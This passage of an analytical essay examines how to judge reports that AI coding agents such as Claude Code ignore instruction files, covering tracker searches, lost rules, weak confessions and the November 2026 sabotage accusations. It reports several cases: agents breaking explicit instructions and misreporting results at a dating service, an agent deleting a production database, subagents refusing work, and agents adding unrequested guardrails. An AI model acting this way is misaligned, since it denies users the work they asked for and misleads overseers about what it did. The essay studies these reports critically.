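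The vendor's reply was often inconclusive. In 22 of the 67 issues a developer attributed the fault to the model, and in 11 the project accepted a change to the harness. In another 24, developers took part without settling where the fix belonged, and in the remaining 10 no developer engaged. These were among the most discussed issues in the trackers, so an ordinary complaint about an ignored instruction presumably gets even less attention.

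In one exchange about Codex overwriting a user's changes to a file without asking, the user proposed that the harness check the file's version before applying the model's edits. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Such a fix may arrive months later in a new model, with no code change linked to the issue. For complaints about model behaviour, then, neither the absence of a linked fix nor the closure of an issue is good evidence of whether the fault persists.

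### Counting issues that mention CLAUDE.md

People who cite the trackers seldom code issues by hand. They type a few words into the search box and quote the number of results. That number depends on choices that the quotation rarely includes, as these searches of the Claude Code tracker show:

```
is:issue is:open in:title "ignores CLAUDE.md"
is:issue in:title "ignores CLAUDE.md"
is:issue "ignores CLAUDE.md"
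is:issue CLAUDE.md ignores
is:issue label:bug CLAUDE.md ignores
```

The first search returns only open issues with that exact phrase in the title. The issue by chrispicht about agents launched in parallel has the phrase in its title, so the search would find it only while it was open. Removing `is:open` adds the matching issues that bots and staff have closed, including duplicates. Removing `in:title` extends the search to descriptions and comments, and removing the quotation marks allows the words to appear apart. These changes can only add results, while the label in the last line excludes any issue that the labelling model classified as something other than a bug.

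A wider search also picks up issues unrelated to violations. *Cluster tracker*, a page by the maker of an add-on for Claude Code, grouped the issues in Claude Code's tracker by topic in May 2026. The largest feature request, with 5,185 reactions, asked Anthropic to support AGENTS.md. One follow-up request and 173 other issues also mentioned the file in their text or comments, and many of these presumably asked for support too. Since Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md by default until September, few of them can have been about Claude breaking a rule that the harness had loaded from the file.

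Even the widest of the five searches would miss complaints worded differently. The lint complaint on Cursor's forum had a title about "misaligned priorities" that made Claude "violate rules", but the title didn't mention ignoring anything or include a file name. A developer who wrote "it edited dist again" might not mention CLAUDE.md. Adding synonyms such as "violates", "disregards" and "doesn't follow" would find more of these complaints, but also more about files that failed to load, which are harness defects.

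A count from a tracker's search box needs to be reported with at least the exact query and the date, because the same search of open issues can return fewer results a month later even if the agent hasn't changed. To estimate how many of the results describe real violations, someone would have to read a random sample of them and check whether the rule was in force. Estimating how many complaints the search missed would require a sample of the whole tracker, including closed issues.

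## What a single report can prove

The complaint "it ignored my rule" has several possible explanations, and a reader has to know which one applies to tell whether the rule was in force. The instruction file may never have loaded. The rule may have been vague, or another file may have contradicted it. The harness may have dropped the rule from the context during a long session, or the harness's own prompt may have conflicted with it. Or the model may have had a clear rule in its context and broken it, which is what most people who complain seem to believe.

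### Five explanations for the same complaint

Anthropic writes in its guide to debugging Claude Code that when Claude ignores an instruction, the file containing it usually did not load, loaded from an unexpected place, or was overridden by another file. The developer of *whyrule*, a free tool that looks for lost rules, makes a similar claim on the tool's PyPI page. Neither gives figures to support "usually", and both have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells the model and the tool exists to find lost rules.

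Rules can get lost in ways that nobody would notice by reading the file. Claude Code strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md, so a rule inside one never reaches the model. An import loads nothing if somebody has moved the file it points to. A rule limited to certain paths stays out of the context if its pattern matches no file. Recent versions load only the start of a long CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory, with a note telling Claude to read the rest.

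Without a version number, nobody can tell whether a complaint about AGENTS.md describes a rule violation or a file that Claude Code wasn't designed to read. Koch's *Claude Code doesn't read your AGENTS.md* warned that Claude Code silently ignores the file, and plenty of older advice says the same. That stopped being true in September 2026 for projects without a CLAUDE.md. Anthropic ties the change to version 2.1.277, although some sessions, such as those on Amazon's Bedrock service, needed version 2.1.281. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts as a CLAUDE.md here, so a developer who adds one for personal notes can lose the team's shared rules while everyone else's agent still loads them.

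A developer can largely check whether Claude Code had a rule in its context by running `/context all`, which lists the instruction files loaded at the start of the session. Files in subdirectories load later and do not appear there, but a hook called `InstructionsLoaded` can log when and why each one loads. Subagents are harder to check. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, cites an analysis by Amit Kothari that found that two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, skip CLAUDE.md and that the session transcript never shows this. If one of them breaks a rule, a listing from the main session would wrongly suggest that the subagent had the rule in its context.

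Even when an instruction file has loaded, a report that Claude broke one of its rules can be weak evidence. Claude can't clearly break a rule like "format code properly", because almost any formatting fits somebody's idea of proper. Contradictions between rules are harder to spot from outside. If a developer's personal file specifies tabs and the project's file specifies two spaces, Claude Code loads both, neither overrides the other, and Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either. Whichever it follows, the developer can truthfully quote a rule that it broke. A report therefore needs to include all the instructions in force, not just the broken rule.

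Breaking a rule in a long instruction file is still a violation, because the rule is explicit and in the context. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because longer files reduce compliance. tianpan.co describes developers who add a clearer rule each time Claude disobeys, until the file is 400 lines long and Claude ignores more rules than ever. A developer who reports a violation should mention the file's length, since it helps explain why the rule was broken.

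The harness can also remove a rule during the session. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction. AI Digests' *OpenClaw Wiped a Security Researcher's Inbox After She Told It No* (2026) describes a researcher who had told the agent OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. Processing her large inbox triggered compaction, and the agent kept the task but lost the instruction to ask first. A coding agent can lose an instruction in the same way.

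Whether a rule survives compaction depends on where the developer wrote it. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the CLAUDE.md in the project's root folder from disk. It reloads rules in subdirectories only when it next opens a matching file, and it doesn't reload instructions that the developer typed into the chat. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* lists seven ways to instruct the agent, which differ in when they load, whether they survive long sessions and how much authority they carry. A developer who writes "I told it not to" could mean any of them. A transcript that shows when compaction happened would settle some cases, because compaction can't explain why the agent broke a rule before then.

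### When the harness disagrees with the user

Claude Code has built-in guidance on commits and pull requests, and Anthropic tells users whose CLAUDE.md sets different rules to turn that guidance off, which implies that the two can conflict. A developer who doesn't know about the setting would see an agent that keeps ignoring a clear rule about commit messages.

The other violation in chrispicht's issue, number 27032, appears to be a conflict of this kind. The user's CLAUDE.md ruled out a location, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed a directive in the system prompt instead. This still counts as a violation, since the rule was explicit and in force. However, the harness is partly responsible, and Anthropic could fix the conflict by editing the system prompt without changing the model. If a report quotes the directive and gives the version, other people can check for the conflict.

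According to Nahas, in *Your CLAUDE.md Instructions Are Being Ignored*, issue 22309 concerns the reminder mentioned earlier, which Claude Code wraps around CLAUDE.md and which tells the model that the content may not be relevant. A second source, HumanLayer's company blog post *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, gives the reminder's wording and describes how to check it by sending Claude Code's requests through a logging proxy, which records what the harness sends to Anthropic's servers.

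HumanLayer also blames the reminder for ignored rules, but a captured request can't show that. The reminder accompanies CLAUDE.md whether or not Claude follows every rule, so it can't by itself explain why Claude ignored a particular one. It may lower compliance overall, but measuring that would require running the same tasks with and without it.

Issue 49363, as the blog Rentier Digital retells it, is a stronger kind of evidence. A developer ran five subagents in parallel on one pull request, with the same model, harness and prompt. Three refused to work and two finished. According to the blog, the subagents differed only in which files they had to read first, and the harness added a hidden instruction each time one of them read a file. When the parent agent asked one subagent why it had stopped, the subagent answered that "harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions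 in my operational rules".

The blog treats that sentence as revealing the cause. The split between the five subagents is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's account of itself, but it doesn't establish the cause either. If every file read added the same instruction, the two subagents that finished presumably received it too, so something else must explain why they carried on. The blog suggests conversation length. Captured requests from all five would show what each received.

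Edwin Arbus of Anthropic has described another source of conflict. Responding to claims in November 2026 that Claude sabotages its users' work, he said that Claude sometimes clings to rules it has formed for itself during long tasks, RBC-Ukraine reports. An agent that seems to disobey the instruction file for no reason might therefore be following a rule it wrote down an hour earlier. A full transcript could show that rule, but a screenshot of the final action would not.

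### When the model had the rule and broke it

A reader can establish this explanation only by ruling out the other four, because nothing in a session directly shows that it is correct. If a report omits the context listing or the conversation, the explanation remains unproven, however plausible it is.

Issue 37857, partly reposted in SynapseAI's *Claude Code repeatedly ignores explicit CLAUDE.md instructions and saved feedback memories*, comes closer than most reports to proving that an agent ignored its rules. The developer's protocol for finishing work had rules in bold, tables of what to verify and step-by-step instructions. Claude reported a fix as done without deploying it to the server, and a colleague of the developer confirmed that nothing had changed. After a correction, Claude deployed the fix but skipped the commit that the protocol also required. The developer adds that Claude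 can recite the rules word for word when asked but doesn't follow them.

The colleague's check shows that the fix wasn't live, regardless of what the agent or the annoyed developer believed, but it doesn't show why. The rules seem clear enough to rule out vagueness as the cause, and the agent recited them, so the file probably wasn't missing.

But the complaint also covers saved memories, which Claude Code handles differently from CLAUDE.md. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only an index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 KB, and Claude opens the detailed files when it decides it needs them. A correction stored in one of those files may not have been in context when Claude acted, even though Claude could find and quote it when asked.

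SynapseAI's repost also adds a diagnosis, attributing the failure to "insufficient grounding, missing verification, or high sampling temperature". That would fit almost any mistake by a language model, and nothing in the reposted text supports it. The solution section contains the rest of the complaint. Reposts like this can help a reader find the original issue but shouldn't replace it.

The model named in a report also matters. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, or were more likely to follow those near the end of the context than those near the start. An old complaint about an ignored rule at the top of a long file may therefore describe a weakness that is smaller or absent in newer models.

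When several models break the same rule in the same harness, the evidence is useful but ambiguous. In *Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules*, a developer who had tried three models wondered whether the fault lay in language models generally. It may, but the three models also shared the developer's rules and Cursor's prompt, either of which could have contributed.

### Screenshots and transcripts

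A genuine screenshot can prove that an agent ran a command, but not that the command was forbidden at the time, because it shows only the few lines the user chose to capture. The rule in chrispicht's issue banned parallel agents without permission, so a screenshot of three agents starting would prove little unless the reader could also see that the user had not agreed to them earlier in the conversation.

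A full transcript shows the order of events and, most importantly, the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands it ran and the files it opened. These can contradict what the agent says. In *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a developer describes a hook that occasionally orders Claude to reread an instruction file, and accuses Claude of having lied. The hook requires Claude's first tool call to be a read of that file, even if the text is already in its context. A full transcript shows whether Claude made that call, so nobody has to rely on the agent's word or the developer's.

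Transcripts also have gaps, as with Hyrax's subagents. Only a captured request shows exactly what the model received, and probably very few people who file a complaint have one. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after a set period, so a developer who waits too long may have no transcript left to attach.

### What a confession shows

In many reports, the user asks why the agent broke the rule and the agent admits fault. Some people treat these admissions as the best evidence available. The blog ninetwothree, whose author considers Cursor rules "essentially decorative", cites Claude's admission in issue 7777 and a Cursor thread in which an agent told its user that rules are just text with no enforcement behind them. Anthropic says roughly the same about CLAUDE.md. The evidence for that claim is the vendor's documentation, not what an agent agrees to when accused.

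During the November 2026 row over sabotage, Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, argued against relying on models' confessions. According to RBC-Ukraine, he said that questioning a model about its own actions proves nothing, because it almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that he considers questioning a chatbot after a frustrating session a poor way to debug.

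The argument turns on how often an agent confesses when it has done nothing wrong. Suppose that a developer thinks it equally likely that the model broke a clear rule and that something else, such as a missing file, was responsible. Suppose also that the agent admits fault in 95% of the cases where it broke the rule and in 90% of the cases where it didn't. After a confession, the probability that it broke the rule is

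0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%,

up from 50%. The figures are invented, but the confession would be nearly worthless for any two percentages that close together. A context listing without the file in it would bring the probability down to about zero.

Breunig's "almost always" is a judgement rather than a count, but there is direct evidence that models confess to things they never did. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blog's author got ChatGPT to apologise for telling her to plant radishes too late in the season, although it had given no such advice. It also explained the mistake, saying it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. The explanation is more worrying than the apology, because readers of a bug report are likely to take an agent's stated reason as a clue to the cause.

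Users also shape what the agent admits. Goedecke recounts in *Do not yell at the language model* that after Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, the user told it to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke thinks forcing such admissions is a really bad idea. The apology added nothing to the proof that the agent had deleted the database, since the missing database was the evidence for that.

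Seeing the behaviour recur elsewhere is stronger evidence than a model's admission. In O'Reilly's *My AI kept pushing me to ship so I asked it why*, a developer describes a model that kept postponing fixes. It said it would defer two problems unless the developer wanted them fixed now, then recorded both as deferred in the same response. When the developer challenged it about the habit, it replied, "You're right. I fell back into the carry-forward pattern." The developer was convinced when a separate Claude Code agent, with its own fresh memory, did the same thing. This shows that the fault wasn't limited to one overloaded conversation, though both agents may have shared instructions that encouraged it.

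Breunig's argument applies to admissions of fault and to explanations, but it is weaker against a recital, in which the agent quotes the rule itself. An agent can't reliably quote an unusual rule word for word unless the text is somewhere in its context, so an accurate recital shows that the agent could read the rule at that moment. Anthropic relies on this when it advises users of Claude Code versions before 2.1.280, which did not list an AGENTS.md that Claude had read directly, to ask Claude what its project instructions say.

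An agent's ability to recite a rule after breaking it is limited evidence that it had the rule in context at the time. The agent may have opened the rules file just before answering, which the transcript would show, or the user may have pasted the rule into the question. A path-limited rule may have loaded after the violation. The agent could also have guessed a common rule, such as two-space indentation, from the code. If a subagent broke the rule, the main agent's reciting it doesn't show what the subagent had read.

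### From anecdote to reproducible case

Five checks cover most of what a reader needs from a report:

1. It quotes the rule and describes exactly what the agent did.
2. It shows that the rule was in the context of the agent that acted, preferably with a context listing or a log of loaded files.
3. It names the model and the version of the harness.
4. It includes the transcript from the start of the session to the violation, with tool calls and any compaction.
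5. It gives steps that somebody else can repeat, and says how many attempts failed.

A report that passes only the first check is an anecdote. One that passes the first three is a documented case, and other people can judge the cause from the transcript. A case is reproducible once someone else follows the steps and sees the same result. If the steps are short, the transcript may be unnecessary.

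Issue 37857, as reposted, does poorly on this scale, while sthaber1's bug report on Cursor's forum, *Cursor loads CLAUDE.md*, does well. The user had turned off Cursor's setting for loading other tools' rule files and found that the agent still had the contents of CLAUDE.md.

| Check | Issue 37857, as SynapseAI reposted it | sthaber1's bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and action | Describes the actions, but only the style of the rules | Any text in CLAUDE.md; the agent recites it with the setting off |
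| Rule in context | Claude recited the rules when asked | The recital, without opening any files, is the evidence |
| Model and version | Neither | Cursor 2.4.21, build of January 22, 2026 |
| Transcript | None | Hardly needed, because the steps are so short |
| Repeatable steps | None | Another person repeated them and saw the fault |

The repost is therefore an anecdote, although the colleague's confirmation makes it a better one than most. sthaber1's report is a reproducible case, but of a harness defect, not a rule violation. Harness defects are usually easier to reproduce because they depend less on what the model generates. Even so, the person who tested this one saw the fault only on the first run after changing the setting, so anyone who skipped that run would have found nothing wrong.

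The number of attempts matters much more for violations by the model. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tries, the chance of seeing no violation in ten tries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So a maintainer who tries a prompt ten times and sees good behaviour has not refuted the report. With 30 tries, that chance falls to about 4%.

Anthropic's debugging guide describes a command, `claude --safe-mode`, that could make such attempts more informative by starting a session without CLAUDE.md, hooks, plugins and most other customisations. The developer in issue 37857 could ask for the same kind of fix 30 times with the protocol loaded and 30 times in safe mode, and count how often Claude failed to deploy. If the counts were similar, the protocol would be having little effect, whatever Claude said when asked. If Claude failed far less often with the protocol loaded, the developer would have a real violation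 to report and a rough idea of how rare it was.

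## How attention multiplies reports and figures

Most people hear about a broken rule because somebody repeated the story, not because they read the tracker. Retelling can make one event look like many. A prominent complaint can also prompt other users to report events they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and one person's guess at a figure can look like a measurement after a few articles repeat it. The accusations against Claude in late November 2026 illustrate the first two effects, and two much-quoted numbers about Cursor and Claude Code illustrate the third.

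### The sabotage claims of November 2026

On Tuesday, November 24, Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. He had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage that sends Claude's work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Neon instead. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied the next day. He said the company does not degrade answers about AI research while a model is serving users, though it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. In a Reddit thread about the post, many users said the same thing had happened to them.

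People found the accusation easy to believe because Anthropic had done something similar in June. The system card for Fable 5 (a document describing the model's behaviour and risks) announced safeguards that would limit the model's help with developing large language models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, who called this "secret sabotage". Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguards within two days and apologised. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that the safeguards affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. The article is unsympathetic to Anthropic and has the fullest chronology of the November claims.

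More reports appeared over the Thanksgiving holiday. On Thursday night Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, posted pictures meant to show that Claude had spoiled a training project. By Friday morning Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, was accusing Claude of secretly dropping his members' skin-tone preferences and sabotaging a model that estimates IQ. A mobile game developer and a programmer known as Wappy added their own cases. Late on Friday Arbus replied to them all. Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", he wrote, and some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks to rules it made for itself during a long task. The news site TechCrunch then reported the dispute, and other outlets repeated its story.

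### What each side offered as evidence

Kozloski's evidence came in two parts of very different quality. The first was Neon's output when he prompted it to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code. The output was that Claude had, but the prompt had already told the model what to look for. Hours later he posted a timeline that an engineer had pulled from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the code history, along with Neon's summary and four redacted exhibits.

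According to that timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead said on October 20 to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within an hour and a half, Claude's helper agents had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and shelved it along with skin tone. On October 22 Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Its review agent said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted them. On November 19 Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included, and eleven minutes later noted that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences about looks left. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

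If the logs are accurate, the agents broke an explicit instruction and misreported the result, which makes this one of the better documented cases in the wave. The logs don't show a motive. The filter also threw out preferences that mentioned freckles, because Keeper's model doesn't track them, and that looks more like crude code than an ideological project. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, objected to the word "silently". Claude had told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and the summary submitted with the code for review mentioned it. Kozloski replied that no human reads every line at a company shipping about a million lines a week, and that nobody had asked for the rule in the first place, which is compatible with Crémieux's objection.

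Astropulse compared two sprite models. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Neon drew clean images after 4,000. Arbus objected that this was not a side-by-side test because the Neon session had started on top of Claude's work, and asked for session IDs. Astropulse said on Saturday that he was collecting them.

Wappy's evidence looks the most like a measurement because it has a denominator, which almost no public complaint does. He had Neon audit 40 days of work by Claude models, and it classed 142 of 413 commits to his harness (34%) as "security theater". But the prompt told Neon to find where Claude had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and nobody gave Neon the same prompt for commits by another model or by a person. If Neon would class a third of anyone's commits as security theater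 with that prompt, the 34% is no evidence against Claude. The game developer, Youssof Al Toukhi, counted 58 unwanted policies in his game, but his audit traced only about 40 of them to AI agents.

Anthropic offered less that an outsider could check. Arbus relied on the company's account of how it trained the models, and qualified his explanation with "as far as we can tell" and "some reports". He published no session data and no count of how often overcaution occurs. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, asked for third-party benchmarks or audits, a reasonable request after June. Some evidence does favour Anthropic's account. The commit that removed Keeper's preferences lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, and the Swedish report *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera*, from Realtid, notes that models outside the training restrictions also cling to rules they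 made themselves. The limits on Fable 5.2 therefore poorly explain what happened at Keeper.

Drew Breunig explained his warning about confessions at greater length in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026), where he wrote that he had seen screenshots and hearsay but nobody "releasing full traces or experiments we can replicate". Keeper's exhibits go some way towards that, but they are excerpts that one party chose. Breunig's explanation is that vendors train models to make decisions without asking, and that users who dislike the decisions see incompetence or sabotage. In his experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without telling him. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models whose guardrails had been removed. This is one developer's experience, but it weighs against a motive specific to Anthropic.

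### One event told many times

RBC-Ukraine, Realtid and the Romanian site Playtech, in *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, soon published articles that credited TechCrunch's as the source. With articles by Pearl, Freedom Bunker and the site Barlark, that makes six in four languages. All six report the claims of Schirano and Kozloski and include Arbus's denial. A reader who saw several of them might suppose that the complaints came from many countries.

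Details change as outlets repeat the story. Realtid's introduction attributes the accusation to "several experts", although the people it then names are Schirano and the head of a dating company. RBC-Ukraine dates the posts to the weekend, but the first appeared on Tuesday. Someone coding reports by date or type of user would copy these small errors into the data.

Retelling is the easiest of these distortions to correct, because the copies usually share a name, a company or a screenshot. Merging the copies, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues did with the posts they collected from X, brings the count back to the number of events. Merging is harder when a retelling leaves out the identifying details. For example, "A dating app found that Claude had rewritten its matching rules" could refer to Keeper or to another company.

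In one of the odder retellings, according to Freedom Bunker, a user pressed Claude about the Keeper story until it called the episode "sabotage of that user", though it said it couldn't tell whether there had been a motive. This was at most Claude's opinion of a story it had been told, but someone who saw only a screenshot could easily mistake it for an admission.

### Posts that prompt other posts

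Merging duplicates does not correct for prompted reports, because each one describes a different event. Astropulse said he had seen the posts about Claude sabotaging research, was sceptical, and "tested it on my own work". Without Schirano's post, he might have blamed his training data, or himself, and moved on. In the earlier formula, a prominent complaint raises *p*, the chance that a user blames the agent and posts. It also raises *d*, the chance of noticing, because people go back and audit work they had already accepted.

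When people go back through their records, they also report events later than they happened. Kozloski posted on November 27 about changes that happened mostly in October, according to his logs, and Wappy's audit covered 40 days. A chart of these complaints by posting date would peak sharply in Thanksgiving week, even though the events were spread over about six weeks.

The effect can be large even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose Tool A's ten reports in the earlier invented example came from a normal week, in which users notice 10,000 violations and post one in a thousand. After a viral complaint, they post five in a thousand of that week's violations, which makes 50 reports. They also post one in a thousand of the 50,000 violations they noticed over the previous five weeks, which adds 50 more. The total is 100 reports, ten times the usual number, at the same violation rate.

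The same thing happens on a small scale in ordinary forum threads. The title of *Another "rules don't work" post*, on Cursor's forum, indicates that it follows similar complaints. Its author had made a rule global, linked it in the context and edited the description so that it always applied, but it still didn't work. Someone replied agreeing "100%" and added a complaint about a rule that Cursor should never use personal pronouns. The person who replied had evidently had this problem for some time and mentioned it here because someone else had complained.

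Voting determines which complaints attract further reports. On Reddit, a complaint that gets a few early upvotes reaches more readers, some of whom add similar stories underneath. An equally justified complaint that starts with two downvotes may reach almost nobody. Anger presumably helps too, since an accusation of sabotage gives readers more to react to than a report that an agent was overcautious. A complaint's final score doesn't show how much it owes to merit and how much to a lucky start, so the size of a thread is weak evidence of how common the fault is.

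Reports prompted by attention can still be right. From late August 2025, complaints about Claude's coding piled up on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some said only that it had got much worse, while others gave detailed bug reports. Users suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling its models, and sceptics blamed long conversations and messy codebases. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* reports that Anthropic then confirmed two bugs affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, which it had fixed, and said that user feedback had helped it find them. It denied ever degrading quality on purpose. In spring 2026, after complaints that included an AMD engineer's GitHub issue, Anthropic traced reports of forgetfulness and repetition to a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. In both cases the complaints were right that something was wrong, but if Anthropic's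 account is accurate, the most popular theory of the first wave, deliberate throttling, was false.

### How a guess becomes a statistic

In arguments about instruction files, people often say that Cursor rules work 20 to 25% of the time and that half of all tokens in Claude Code go to asking Claude again to follow its instructions. Both figures appear, in nearly the same words, in two articles titled *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract*, one by Tech Trenches and one by NineTwoThree (2026). Each article also tells, in the first person, how the author went back from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.5 after the model broke three rules about types. They are probably one author's text published twice, so counting them as two sources would also count the same developer's return to Opus 4.5 twice.

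The articles credit the Cursor figure of 20 to 25% to "one developer" on Cursor's forum, and the token figure to issue 668 in the Claude Code tracker. They don't name either person or say which model was involved, how many cases the estimate was based on or how anyone counted them. A reader can look up issue 668, but "one developer" isn't enough to identify who produced the Cursor figure. Both articles say "estimated" or "estimates", but that word is easily lost when someone quotes the number.

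The 20 to 25% is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent follows any given rule about a quarter of the time, or that it gets through about a quarter of tasks without breaking a single rule. These are far apart. An agent that follows each of ten rules 87% of the time, independently, completes a task with all ten intact in

0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25%

of cases. So the same figure could describe an agent that usually disregards its rules or one that follows each of them most of the time.

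The token figure measures the share of usage spent on corrections, not how often the agent breaks a rule. Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens. If each correction takes another 10,000, corrections make up half of usage only if the agent breaks a rule in every task. If each correction takes 40,000, because the agent has to undo a large change first, one violation in every four tasks is enough. Corrections of that size are plausible, since the three parallel agents in chrispicht's issue used about 27,000 tokens between them.

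The figures gain authority partly from being cited alongside research. Both articles first cite a Tsinghua University benchmark in which, by their account, the best models followed fewer than 30% of instructions perfectly. A few paragraphs later, they cite a developer on Cursor's forum who gave a figure of 20 to 25%. The two numbers seem to confirm each other, even though the first came from a test with a known set of instructions and the second may reflect an unusually bad week.

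Other Cursor users have given quite different impressions, but the quotable number is the one that spread. *CursorRules not being followed or applied* reports that agents break the rules "every time", which would make compliance zero. *Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules* reports that Claude normally followed them.

A user on the same forum proposed a better method in the bug report *Cursor Does Not Respect Rules*. It is to choose rules that require unusual behaviour, so that compliance is obvious, then enter ten prompts and record whether Cursor followed the rule each time. Because the number of prompts is known, this gives a violation rate. Unusual rules are sensible because an agent may follow an ordinary rule by habit without having read it, but they probably give a higher violation rate than a typical rules file would. Ten prompts are too few for a precise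 estimate. If Cursor followed the rule in two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true compliance rate would run from about 3% to 56%.

Repetition does less damage when readers can check the claim. They can't check an estimate attributed only to "one developer". Tech Trenches and NineTwoThree also repeat the claim about the reminder that Claude Code wraps around CLAUDE.md, but readers can test that claim with HumanLayer's logging proxy.

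### Automated and paid posting

Automated accounts could add to this by posting invented complaints, which a language model can write convincingly, including a plausible transcript. They could also upvote and repost genuine complaints. This would be harder to detect, because every complaint in the resulting thread might be real even though fake attention had prompted it.

Automated retelling already happens openly. Barlark's *Anthropic Insists Claude Is Not Sabotaging Work, Merely Enforcing Its Own Rules* (2026) has the byline "Filed by claude-sonnet-5-5", so a Claude model apparently wrote the article about the accusations against Claude. Barlark labels its articles, but a site that didn't would be hard to tell from a small news outlet, and either one adds another hit to a search.

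There is much less evidence of fake or paid complaints in the communities around coding tools. None of the accounts of the November wave contains any, and the main accusers posted under names or handles linked to businesses or projects. Rivals did stand to gain, since Schirano's add-on sends work to Astra and Neon, and Kozloski and Wappy used Neon for auditing. That is a reason to check the claims, but a user who really had lost work to Claude would probably switch to a competitor too.

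Commercial interest is easier to see when complaints are republished. NineTwoThree's version of the article ends by offering readers a free toolkit for planning AI projects, and SynapseAI reposted issue 37857 on a page where it asks visitors to star its own project. Both could use real complaints that were already freely available on the trackers.

Session IDs, which Arbus requested from Astropulse, offer some protection against invented complaints because Anthropic can check whether the session exists and what the agent did in it. Other readers can't, so they have to trust the user's excerpts or Anthropic's summary.

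## What vendors know, disclose and gain

Anthropic could check Astropulse's session IDs because Claude Code normally sends its requests through the company's own servers. In principle, a vendor therefore also has the sessions in which nothing went wrong, which outsiders lack. An Anthropic report on how people use the tool gives an idea of the scale, drawing on about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The report covers the work people do and how much coding expertise they need, rather than broken rules.

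Turning such sessions into a violation rate would take a lot of work, because a person, or more likely a model, would have to read each CLAUDE.md, find the occasions on which each rule applied and judge whether the agent followed it. Anthropic also describes its method as privacy-preserving, which may limit how closely it can examine one developer's rules. It may therefore not know its own violation rate, and its silence isn't evidence that the rate is high.

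### Who gains when an agent looks disobedient

Vendors have conflicting interests in complaints. In April 2026, after a wave of complaints, Anthropic thanked the users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, and said they had allowed it to find and fix the faults. In the same weeks, the complaints were driving customers away. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

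The `/feedback` command in Claude Code sends complaints to Anthropic privately. A vendor that steers users towards such a command still learns about its product's faults, but the complaints don't appear on the public tracker. The number of public issues therefore depends partly on how well the vendor advertises its private channel. The vendor's motive need not be to hide complaints, since a private report can include a session that the user could never publish.

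Rivals gain when a dissatisfied customer leaves. Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD, who made that spring's best-known complaint about Claude Code, said her team had already switched to another provider, according to the investment platform Longport.

Companies that sell rule checkers have an even more direct interest, because their products look more useful when agents seem to behave worse. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested one such product, CodeAssure. She planted 31 defects, most of them breaches of project rules, in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects, and had three Claude models repair them in Claude Code. The small, medium and large models produced a sound repair in 26%, 46% and 45% of runs when working alone, and in 69%, 90% and 93% when given CodeAssure's findings.

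Laura Wynter, the study's only author, holds positions at Singapore Management University and at CodeAssure Labs, which develops and sells the checker. She declares the conflict of interest and describes her safeguards. She wrote the defects and the scoring rules before any agent ran, the scoring doesn't use the checker, and the outcome of every run is public. The agents' transcripts, code changes and exact instructions are available only under a confidentiality agreement. She also reports a result unfavorable to the checker. In one case it flagged only one of four broken function calls. In four of five runs, the smallest model then fixed only that call, although it had repaired all four every time it worked without the checker.

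The comparison still favours the checker. Wynter configured CodeAssure with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, whereas only four of the ten projects had an instruction file for the agents to read. In the other six, an agent working alone had to infer the rules from the code. Wynter planted the breaches herself, and an agent that fails to repair a breach of a rule nobody gave it hasn't violated a rule in the sense used here. The 45% is therefore not evidence that the largest model follows fewer than half of its rules, though a vendor could easily quote it that way on a sales page.

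### The stop-hook count

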